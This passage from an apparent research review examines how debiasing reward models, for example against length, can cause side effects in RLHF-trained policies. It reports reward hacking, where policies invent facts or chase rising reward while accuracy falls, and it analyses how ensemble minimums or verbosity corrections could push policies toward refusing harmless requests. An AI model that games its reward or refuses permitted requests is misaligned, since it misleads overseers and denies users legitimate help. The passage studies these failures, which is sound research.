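Another test supports the idea that the policy had begun to make things up when unconstrained. When Wu and colleagues removed the factual accuracy model, relevance reached its highest level, 71.6%, but only 64.0% of sentences counted as correct. The policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented many of its facts. Removing the relevance model instead lengthened answers from 102 to 179 on average, as the policy copied large amounts of text. The share of correct sentences also fell, from 82.5% to 77.1%, so longer answers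 were not always more accurate.

### Other penalties

Two other studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite suggest that length penalties can reduce quality in other settings. Park and colleagues (2024) added a per-token length penalty to DPO, which in theory should produce the same policy as subtracting the penalty from the reward. On a summarisation task, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of the KL penalty. Park and colleagues considered the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, and the judge, GPT-4, may have preferred longer summaries.

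The second study, *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), examined models trained to reason at length before answering. It found that penalising length throughout training can make the reasoning collapse, so that the policy is rewarded for brevity but performs worse. The GRPO experiment did not test for this risk, because MMLU required only a single letter and none of the other tests required a worked solution.

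A fixed penalty on length also can't adapt if the policy starts to exploit something else. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses penalties that change during training. In clinical counselling and creative writing, policies trained on the reward model alone kept earning higher scores from it, but their results on separate quality benchmarks began to fall. With the changing penalties, quality improved for much longer and ended above the ordinary policies' peak. The researchers suggest that the penalties steer the policy away from spurious features. These benchmarks measure the overall quality of counselling and writing, so a policy could improve on them and still become overconfident.

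## Evidence from language classifiers and fairness interventions

Researchers found side effects of debiasing in text and image classifiers years before they looked for them in reward models. A classifier assigns each input to a category, and the correct category is usually known. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy separately on inputs where a shortcut gives the right answer and on inputs where it gives the wrong one. Many reward model studies leave out this comparison.

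### Word overlap as a shortcut

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the first sentence usually implies the second when they share most of their words, so a classifier can do well just by checking for shared words. The HANS test contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains every word of "The actor danced" but doesn't imply it.

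Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained BERT, an early language model, on MNLI. It was right on 84.6% of ordinary test pairs but only 61.1% of pairs in HANS, where guessing would give 50%. They then compared several debiasing methods, including product of experts, an existing method that first trains a weak classifier on word overlap alone. It then adds the weak classifier's log probabilities to the main classifier's while the main one trains, and discards the weak one afterwards.

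Suppose there are two possible labels and the main classifier gives each 50%. If the weak classifier gives the right label 90%, the combined probability is also 90%, so the main classifier has little left to learn from the pair. If word overlap is misleading and the weak classifier gives the right label only 10%, the combined probability is 10%. The training signal to the main classifier is proportional to the remaining error, which is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, so it is nine times as strong on the second pair.

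Product of experts raised accuracy on HANS to 69.2% but lowered it on the ordinary test by 1.6 points. Utama and colleagues attributed most of the loss to pairs that the weak classifier could solve, because the main classifier had learned too little from them. Adding the weak classifier back at test time recovered the lost accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS.

The trade-off was much larger for a second task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. The ordinary test uses questions from Quora. PAWS uses pairs of questions that contain nearly the same words, and most of these pairs are not duplicates.

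| Method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Learned-mixin is a version of product of experts in which the main classifier learns when to use the weak one. Both methods gained about 40 points on PAWS pairs with different meanings and lost about 26 on pairs with the same meaning. The unweighted average of the two PAWS scores rose from 53% to about 60%, so the methods did more than reverse the bias. But they missed many more duplicates among ordinary questions.

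Confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues' own method, keeps every training pair but teaches the classifier to be less certain where word overlap gives away the answer. If an ordinary classifier gives the right label 90% probability and the weak classifier gives it 80%, the new target for a three-way choice is about 47%. The method worked very well on MNLI, matching product of experts on HANS (69.1%) with no loss on the ordinary test. It helped far less on the Quora question pairs, where word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, which leaves few examples to learn anything else from.

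The method also improved calibration as a side effect. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points. Learned-mixin, which targets the same shortcut, increased the gap to 9.9 points.

### How far the trade-off applies to reward models

Product of experts uses exactly the same arithmetic for reward models as for classifiers. With two labels, the method adds the log odds of two classifiers, and in the Bradley-Terry model the log odds are the difference between two answers' scores. Shen and colleagues therefore performed the same operation when they trained a reward model jointly with a small model that detects mostly length. This weakens the training signal from pairs in which the longer answer won. In safety data, it could harm judgments of harmless requests, as in *Patterning in Practice*.

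Shinoda and colleagues compare the classifier trade-off with the effect of length corrections on reward models. Calibration has opposite effects on easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench, which resembles the PAWS results.

A loss of accuracy on ordinary data is harder to interpret for a reward model than for a classifier. Whether two questions are duplicates doesn't depend on how many words they share, so an extra error on the Quora test is a real error. But a reward model may lose accuracy on preference data only because its preference for length has weakened, as Zhao and colleagues argued.

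### Suppressing one shortcut among several

Product of experts removes one known shortcut, but real data contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts. A classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the cars appear in front of a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

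The researchers gave some debiasing methods labels for only one of the two shortcuts. One method, SUBG, discards training images until each combination of car type and labelled shortcut is equally common, much like balancing preference data by length. Another, gDRO, gives more weight to whichever combination the classifier currently performs worst on. The table converts their results into accuracies, and its first column covers images in the same proportions as the training data.

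| Method and labelled shortcut | Usual mixture | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| SUBG, background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| SUBG, object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| gDRO, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| gDRO, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| SUBG, both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
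| gDRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Each method fixed the shortcut it had labels for and did worse on the other. Balancing the objects cut accuracy on cars with an unusual background from 82.3% to 32.9%. Some of that loss may come from having less data, since balancing for one shortcut leaves about 10% of the images, but gDRO discards none and shows the same pattern. Balancing for both shortcuts leaves about 1%, which probably explains why accuracy on the usual mixture fell to 71.1%.

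All four methods that targeted one shortcut still beat ordinary training when both shortcuts were unusual, which was the hardest case. Li and colleagues describe their results as mitigating one shortcut while amplifying another, which is true of single shortcuts but omits this improvement.

The effects were much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in which shortcuts arose naturally. Retraining a classifier's last layer on images with altered textures reduced its accuracy drop on restyled images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while its drop on images with changed backgrounds grew only from 5.2 to 5.7 points. UrbanCars shows that the effect can be severe, but because its training data contains strong, independent shortcuts, its results don't show how large the effect usually is.

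### Lost support or stronger reliance?

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains theoretically why single cases get worse while the worst case improves. The paper studies a linear classifier whose inputs contain one relevant feature and several shortcuts that are independent of one another given the label. Each feature contributes a fixed amount for or against the right answer, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Training on edited examples in which one shortcut varies at random sets that shortcut's contribution to zero and leaves the balance among the others unchanged.

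The same arithmetic applies to a pair of answers. Suppose correctness adds 1.0 points to an answer's score, greater length adds 0.8 and greater confidence adds 1.2. The table shows the correct answer's lead over the wrong one.

| Correct answer is | Lead with length | Lead without length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, more confident | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Shorter, more confident | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Longer, less confident | 0.6 | −0.2 |
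| Shorter, less confident | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Removing length makes the model wrong in the third row, where length had offset the bias towards confidence. The model relies on confidence exactly as much as before, but someone who saw only that a benchmark recorded more errors on answers lacking confidence could mistake this for a stronger confidence bias. The worst case, in the last row, improves from −1.0 to −0.2. Alavi proves that in this linear model the worst case never gets worse as training neutralises more shortcuts.

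Experiments with deep networks mostly agree. In one, a network had to identify birds pasted onto photographs and could use the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-case accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralising both shortcuts raised worst-case accuracy to 98.2%. A harder experiment neutralised four of eight shortcuts, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

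One prediction was that neutralising a shortcut would not affect accuracy on images in which every misleading shortcut had already been neutralised. It failed in another experiment, on telling cats from dogs, where accuracy on such images fell by 8.5 points. The network often couldn't recognise the animal and had been relying on the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer. This matters for partly informative features such as length, which could similarly help a reward model judge a proof it can't follow.

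The worst-case guarantee is less reassuring for reward models because it covers a fixed set of possible inputs, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. If the third row describes answers the policy can easily write, it will learn to write the confident wrong ones, and the improvement in the fourth row may not matter. Lamparth and colleagues compare bias substitution in reward models to the shortcut problem in classifiers, but no classifier experiment tests how a policy responds to the reward model.

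The experiments also show that errors in automatically edited training data can reduce accuracy. In the bird images, Alavi neutralised only the background and then let 5% of the edits swap the bird without changing the label. Worst-case accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Training tolerated more errors when both shortcuts were neutralised. RRM and Crome also train on constructed pairs, so they face the same risk when a moved refusal gets the wrong label or a rewrite changes an answer's meaning. Checking a sample of the pairs by hand would provide an estimate of the error rate.

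Word overlap also remains a problem. In Alavi's language experiment, training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentence raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using all 12 worked at least as well as any method of choosing among them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that such tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it now uses relevant features.

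### Erasing a concept from the activations

Other researchers remove a concept, such as gender, from a language model's activations instead of changing its training. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced an influential way to do this, called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, then deletes the direction the classifier used. It repeats both steps with a new classifier each time until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

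Each round deletes a direction completely, including anything else represented along it. In the earlier example, the two numbers are X and X + Z, where Z is the unwanted feature and X could be correctness. The best linear classifier for Z subtracts the first number from the second. Deleting that direction leaves X + Z/2 in both places. This still correlates with Z, so the method needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction. Both numbers are then zero, so X is lost along with Z.

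LEACE, the least-squares method introduced earlier, reaches the same goal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference between the average activations with and without it, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The edited vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

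The fraction estimates how strongly the concept is present, using all the activations. In the example, it is a multiple of Z alone, because the first number can be used to determine how much of the second is due to X. The edit therefore subtracts Z and leaves X in both numbers.

LEACE guarantees only that no linear classifier can detect the concept, so a nonlinear one still might. For a reward model, the guarantee is useful just before the final layer, which is linear. After an edit earlier in the network, later layers could reconstruct the concept. The edit is the smallest possible as measured by distance between activations, but it could still reduce accuracy. If longer answers are more often correct, part of δ represents correctness, and LEACE has to remove whatever part of correctness is linearly predictable from length.

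An edit fitted on answers pooled over many prompts can also leave reward correlated with length among answers to the same prompt, as Huang and colleagues' calibration did. Fitting the edit on differences between answers to the same prompt would avoid this.

### Detoxification and social debiasing

In one case from fairness research, an intervention harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2 and measured how well the resulting models predicted text in different dialects. Detoxification worsened predictions more for African American English than for English associated with white speakers, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

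The researchers traced the problem to the datasets used to define toxicity. These datasets too often label harmless text as toxic when it is written in African American English or mentions minority groups. A model trained to avoid text labeled toxic therefore learns to avoid the dialect too. Reward models trained on harmlessness ratings could learn the same association if annotators make the same mistakes. But the direct evidence is about how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't show how a reward model would score answers in different dialects.

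In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) surveyed five ways of reducing social bias, including iterative nullspace projection. The techniques worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender. Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer tell a sensible sentence from a strange one will also show less preference for stereotypes. After further training on specific language tasks, however, the debiased models did about as well on those tasks as the originals.

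That last result doesn't apply to a reward model edited after training, because no further training follows to repair the damage. More recent work tries to prevent the loss of ability. *BiasGRPO*, for example, trains a policy for fairness using a reward model built specifically for bias, to avoid loss of knowledge.

### When fairness to each group hides unfairness to their intersections

An average can hide side effects even when it covers every group on a developer's list. Kearns and colleagues (2018) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Suppose that a population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman but rejects everyone else. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people. Checking approval rates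 only by race or by gender would therefore miss that the rate in each of the four subgroups is either 0% or 100%.

Checking every intersection quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersections. Kearns and colleagues therefore train an auditor that searches a large family of groups for the one the classifier treats worst. They prove that this search is computationally hard in general, but ordinary learning algorithms can often do it well enough in practice.

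The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's judgments. On average, a reward model could show no length preference across all prompts and no preference for refusals across safety prompts, but still favour short refusals of harmless medical questions. Evaluators would find this bias only by testing that combination of length, refusal and topic.

### Stereotypes and context in reward models

Average scores hide this kind of cancellation in real reward models too. *Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested several with StereoSet, which gives a short context and three possible next sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one unrelated to the context. The figures here come from a later, retitled version of the paper and are converted into percentages.

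| Reward model | Prefers the anti-stereotype to the stereotype | Prefers the stereotype to the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 87% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 91% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 87% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 95% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 44% |

Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotype in only 36% of the gender pairs and 42% of the profession pairs, compared with 57% for race and 60% for religion, even though it looks almost perfectly neutral in the first column. Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

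The second column shows a possible downside of avoiding stereotypes. InternLM2-7B avoided them most, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Best-of-N selection with such a model could favour answers that ignore the prompt. Among 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to have a weaker preference for the relevant sentence (rank correlation 0.63).

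This evidence suggests a trade-off, but it is weaker than it first appears because Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared finished models that differ in many ways, not the same model before and after debiasing. InternLM2-7B also slightly preferred irrelevant sentences to anti-stereotypical ones, so avoiding stereotypes can't fully explain why it chose irrelevant sentences. When the researchers explicitly instructed it to continue the text, it chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs. Its rate of choosing anti-stereotypes also fell, from 59% to about 45%, so it no longer preferred them. The two tendencies therefore moved together within a single model, but the wording of the prompt had a larger effect than most differences between models.

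OffsetBias-8B, a model trained on data designed to reduce evaluators' biases, was one of the three high-ranking models that avoided stereotypes most strongly and did not prefer the relevant sentence. Running StereoSet on the same base model trained with and without those data would show whether the debiasing caused these results.

### Making rewards independent of a category

*GUARD* (2025) trains a reward model so that its scores carry as little information as possible about sensitive or harm-related categories, a broader aim than avoiding particular stereotypes. Like DIR, it minimises mutual information through adversarial training. It also adds a curiosity bonus during PPO to keep the policy's answers varied.

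The resulting reward model was close to neutral in bias on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in how stereotypical they are. Training a policy with it reduced the disparity between categories on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The method also worked with the 19 harm categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

A neutral score is weak evidence of good judgment, since a reward model that scored sentences at random would also be neutral between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. StereoSet also includes irrelevant sentences, which a random scorer would not consistently rank below relevant ones, so a neutral score is stronger evidence when the model also strongly prefers relevant sentences. None of these bias results measures whether the reward model still prefers helpful answers and correct refusals. The curiosity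 bonus also makes it harder to tell which changes in the policy come from debiasing.

Whether independence from harm categories would damage safety judgments depends on what the categories describe. If they describe the topic of the prompt, independence may do little damage. Raising the scores of all answers to questions about weapons by the same amount changes neither the ranking of those answers nor the optimal policy. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) gives a possible example. An ordinary reward model gave markedly different scores to helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two fairer versions narrowed the gap with no significant difference in performance, as one would expect if most of the original gap was between prompts.

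Categories that describe the answer are more dangerous to remove. Suppose that a reward model gives a refusal 1 point, an insult −1 and instructions for making a bomb −6. Making the score independent of the type of harm could give both harmful answers −3.5, so the scores would no longer reflect how serious each harm is. The refusal would still rank first, so benchmark accuracy would not change. But with a KL coefficient of 1, the factor by which the optimal policy favours refusing would fall from about 1,100 to 90 over the bomb instructions and rise from about 7 to 90 over the insult.

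If "harmless" is itself one of the categories, full independence would be even worse, because safe and unsafe answers would have the same distribution of scores and the reward model could no longer favour the safe ones in general. In practice, the ordinary preference loss would work against this, and the outcome would depend on the relative strength of the two objectives.

Fairness research offers a narrower requirement that avoids the worst of these problems. A developer can require scores to be independent of the category only among equally good answers. A refusal of a dangerous request would then score the same whichever group the request mentions, and it would still score higher than compliance. To preserve differences in severity, the developer would also need labels for how harmful each answer is. Those labels would have to be reliable across dialects and groups, or the reward model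 would learn the errors that Xu and colleagues found in toxicity data.

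## Reward ensembles and separate scores for separate qualities

The methods described so far correct one reward model that gives each answer one score. A developer can instead combine the scores of several reward models, or have one model score qualities such as safety and correctness separately. Several models might not all have the same side effect, and with a separate safety score, the developer might find it easier to correct something else without changing how the model judges safety.

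### Three ways to combine scores

A reward ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. The developer can use the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement (usually the standard deviation). Suppose three reward models score three answers to the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?"

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation |
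|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Refusal | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Polished answer about snakes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Model C alone would select the answer about snakes. All three combinations avoid that mistake, but only the average selects the correct instructions. The other two select the refusal, because the models give it similar scores.

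The ensemble's minimum score is meaningful only if the models share a zero point. Preference training doesn't set one, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do and always supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

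### How much ensembles help

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a small language model, five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. A "pretrain ensemble" contains five models that differ in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The five models in a "finetune ensemble" share the same pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

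The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. The preference data evidently left much about the scores undetermined.

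The table shows how often the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward model (largest size) | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
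| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The larger reward model learned from the same preference data, so it could share the ensembles' errors. Ensembles still beat single models when PaLM 2, a general language model, was the judge.

Pretrain ensembles also did best in reinforcement learning. Averaging usually shrinks the spread of scores, so an ensemble could look safer only because it changes the policy less. Eisenstein and colleagues guard against this by training with several penalty strengths and comparing how much reward the policies gain for a given KL divergence.

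### Errors that every model shares

Some patterns appeared in the trained policies whether the reward came from one model or an ensemble of five. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the answers from the policy trained with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

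None of the three ways of combining scores can remove a bias that all the models share. If models A, B and C each add 1 point to long answers, the average and the minimum both rise by 1 point. The standard deviation stays the same, so the penalised average also rises by 1 point.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for trained policies. They average the scores of n reward models drawn at random from the same training process. As n grows, the optimal policy's true reward approaches what it would be under the process's long-run average score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that long-run average favours long answers, adding models brings the policy closer to a biased result.

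Averaging also helps less when the models' errors partly overlap. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes adding models with overlapping errors as adding votes that bring little extra information.

Experiments in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) support this pessimistic view. The paper tested WARM, which is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute because it averages the weights of several reward models into one. It also tested RRM and InfoRM. With all three methods, biased answers scored higher than unbiased ones, and PPO increased the share of biased answers.

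More varied judges may not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of language models from four families, including the policy itself, on whether a maths solution was correct. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

The same reasoning applies to the side effects of debiasing. If a developer removes credit for length from every model in an ensemble, the models all lose the same information about completeness, and averaging can't restore it. An ensemble could still help with side effects that differ between models. For example, removing credit for length might lower the weight on hedging in one model and raise it in another. Eisenstein and colleagues did not use debiased models, so their results don't test this.

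### Why the minimum might favour caution

The refusal in the Python example had the highest minimum score because no model scored it very low. This could happen often, because refusals tend to follow a few standard patterns and reward models may score them consistently, whereas a detailed answer contains more that each model could misjudge. A policy trained on the minimum score could then learn to refuse harmless requests or give vague answers.

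This is an inference from how the minimum works, and none of these experiments tests it. The minimum did slightly worse than the average in the table above, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not count refusals. The vague summaries aren't evidence for it either, because single reward models produced them too. The models could disagree about whether a request deserves a refusal, and then the minimum would penalise the refusal too.

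### A separate score for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reward model with two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Training uses two penalties, much like those in ALBM, a later method by Bu and colleagues. One separates the quality score from length, and the other pushes the two layers' weights to be perpendicular. Unlike ALBM, ODIN has no prompt-dependent weight, and the developer discards the length score after training.

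Perpendicular weights alone would not separate the scores. In the earlier example, the activations are X and X + Z, where X is correctness and Z is length. Two layers that each use one of these activations have perpendicular weights, but their scores have a correlation of 0.71 because both contain X. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the penalty on correlation by itself reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to −0.04. With both penalties, the rank correlation was 0.01.

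Chen and colleagues trained their models on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Zhao and colleagues later re-implemented the method with two other base models and different data.

| Experiment | Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| | ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |
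| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

ODIN removed much less length bias than the near-zero correlation between its scores and answer length suggests. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of Chen and colleagues' test pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary reward model preferred it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's training penalty uses the correlation pooled across prompts, which can miss a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

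In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ODIN left a gap of 19 to 20 points between the two kinds of pair, while their own method reduced it to 8 points or less. They had an interest in their method doing better, but the original results show a larger gap of 37 points.

The trained policies show no clear harm. Chen and colleagues compared policies at matched average answer lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. On TruthfulQA, the policies trained with ODIN scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model. On the reasoning tasks in BBH, they scored between 0.5 points lower and 0.4 points higher. However, both sets of policies scored almost the same on BBH as before training, so the test could hardly have detected a change in reasoning. Human raters preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths. Neither team tested refusals.

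Discarding the length score could also remove useful information. The two scores together account for the annotators' choices, so the length score may include some of the credit that long answers earned by being more complete.

### One verbosity correction for many qualities

ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the StereoSet comparison, goes further in separating scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, including correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. A small network called a gate sets each rating's weight based on the prompt. The weights sum to one, and safety should count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer.

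Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

$$\text{corrected score}_i = \text{score}_i - \lambda_i \times \text{verbosity score}$$

Each λ is chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. λ can differ between ratings, but each rating uses the same λ for every prompt.

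The following invented example uses a λ of 0.5 for all three ratings to show how one correction can affect them differently. Verbosity is in brackets.

| Rating | Better answer | Worse answer | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Complete solution: 0.80 (0.8) | Skips a step: 0.65 (0.4) | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Honesty | Includes a needed caveat: 0.80 (0.6) | Leaves it out: 0.60 (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
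| Safety, dangerous request | Refusal: 0.90 (0.1) | Complies: 0.20 (0.7) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Safety, harmless request | Helpful answer: 0.90 (0.7) | Refusal: 0.95 (0.1) | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the maths solutions and slightly weakens the reward for the caveat. It also makes the safety score favour refusals more strongly, whether or not the request is dangerous.

A separate λ for each rating would change these numbers but might not solve the problem. UltraFeedback consists largely of general instructions, where safety and verbosity may be related differently than they are among refusals. If safety scores fell with verbosity on UltraFeedback, λ would be negative and the correction would favour long answers. A λ of −0.2 would shrink the refusal's lead on the dangerous request from 0.70 to 0.58.

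The gate also affects the total deduction, which is the verbosity score times the weighted average of the λs. Suppose λ is 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for safety. If the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, the model deducts 0.38 times the verbosity score. Swapping the weights lowers the deduction to 0.22 times the score. Maths answers could therefore lose more for their length than answers to risky requests, even though worked solutions often need the length.

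On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 92.2% on Safety and 97.3% on Reasoning, compared with 87.8% and 86.4% for the reward model that Wang and colleagues built it on. The correction evidently doesn't prevent good results in either category, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because ArmoRM also has the gate and additional training data. The gate's data included 80,000 pairs from a collection of maths solutions, which may explain much of the gain in Reasoning.

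Lamparth and colleagues treat ODIN and ArmoRM's correction as examples of removing a single feature. Both could therefore change a policy's confidence or agreement, and good benchmark scores would not rule that out.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside one model

The separate scores in ODIN and ArmoRM come from the same internal activations. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined how two objectives interact when they share a model. They trained 54 small reward models based on SmolLM2 and GPT-2, a third of them only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, a third only on its harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both.

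| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Requests for dangerous content | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Trick questions (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The models trained on both objectives fell between the single-objective models on refusals, but they behaved almost exactly like the helpfulness models on general instructions and trick questions.

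The harmlessness models did well on trick questions but were right on only 15.9% of the general instructions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to answers that only look helpful, which would explain the first result. A preference for plain or short answers would explain both, and Singhal and colleagues found a preference for short answers in a harmlessness model. If this explanation is right, removing a length preference from a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness could affect the two objectives in opposite ways.

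To measure interference, the researchers took the examples that at least one single-objective model judged correctly and calculated what share the combined model also got right. The average was 62% on safety tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. These figures may overstate the loss of ability. If one model always preferred the longer answer and another always preferred the shorter one, at least one of them would be right on nearly every pair, even though neither evaluates the content. The combined model's ordinary accuracy was 61% on the safety tests and 50% on the helpfulness tests, so the new measure adds little information.

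For each objective, the researchers then selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. About half of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to the neurons selected for only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. This overlap means there are about twice as many shared neurons as neurons specific to either objective, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

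Evidence that the objectives conflict within these neurons is weaker. Silencing the most active neurons in the harmlessness models raised accuracy on harmless XSTest requests by 27 points and lowered it on harmful ones by 27. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, both accuracies moved towards 50% and the scores moved closer to zero, which would be expected from any damage that weakens a model's preferences.

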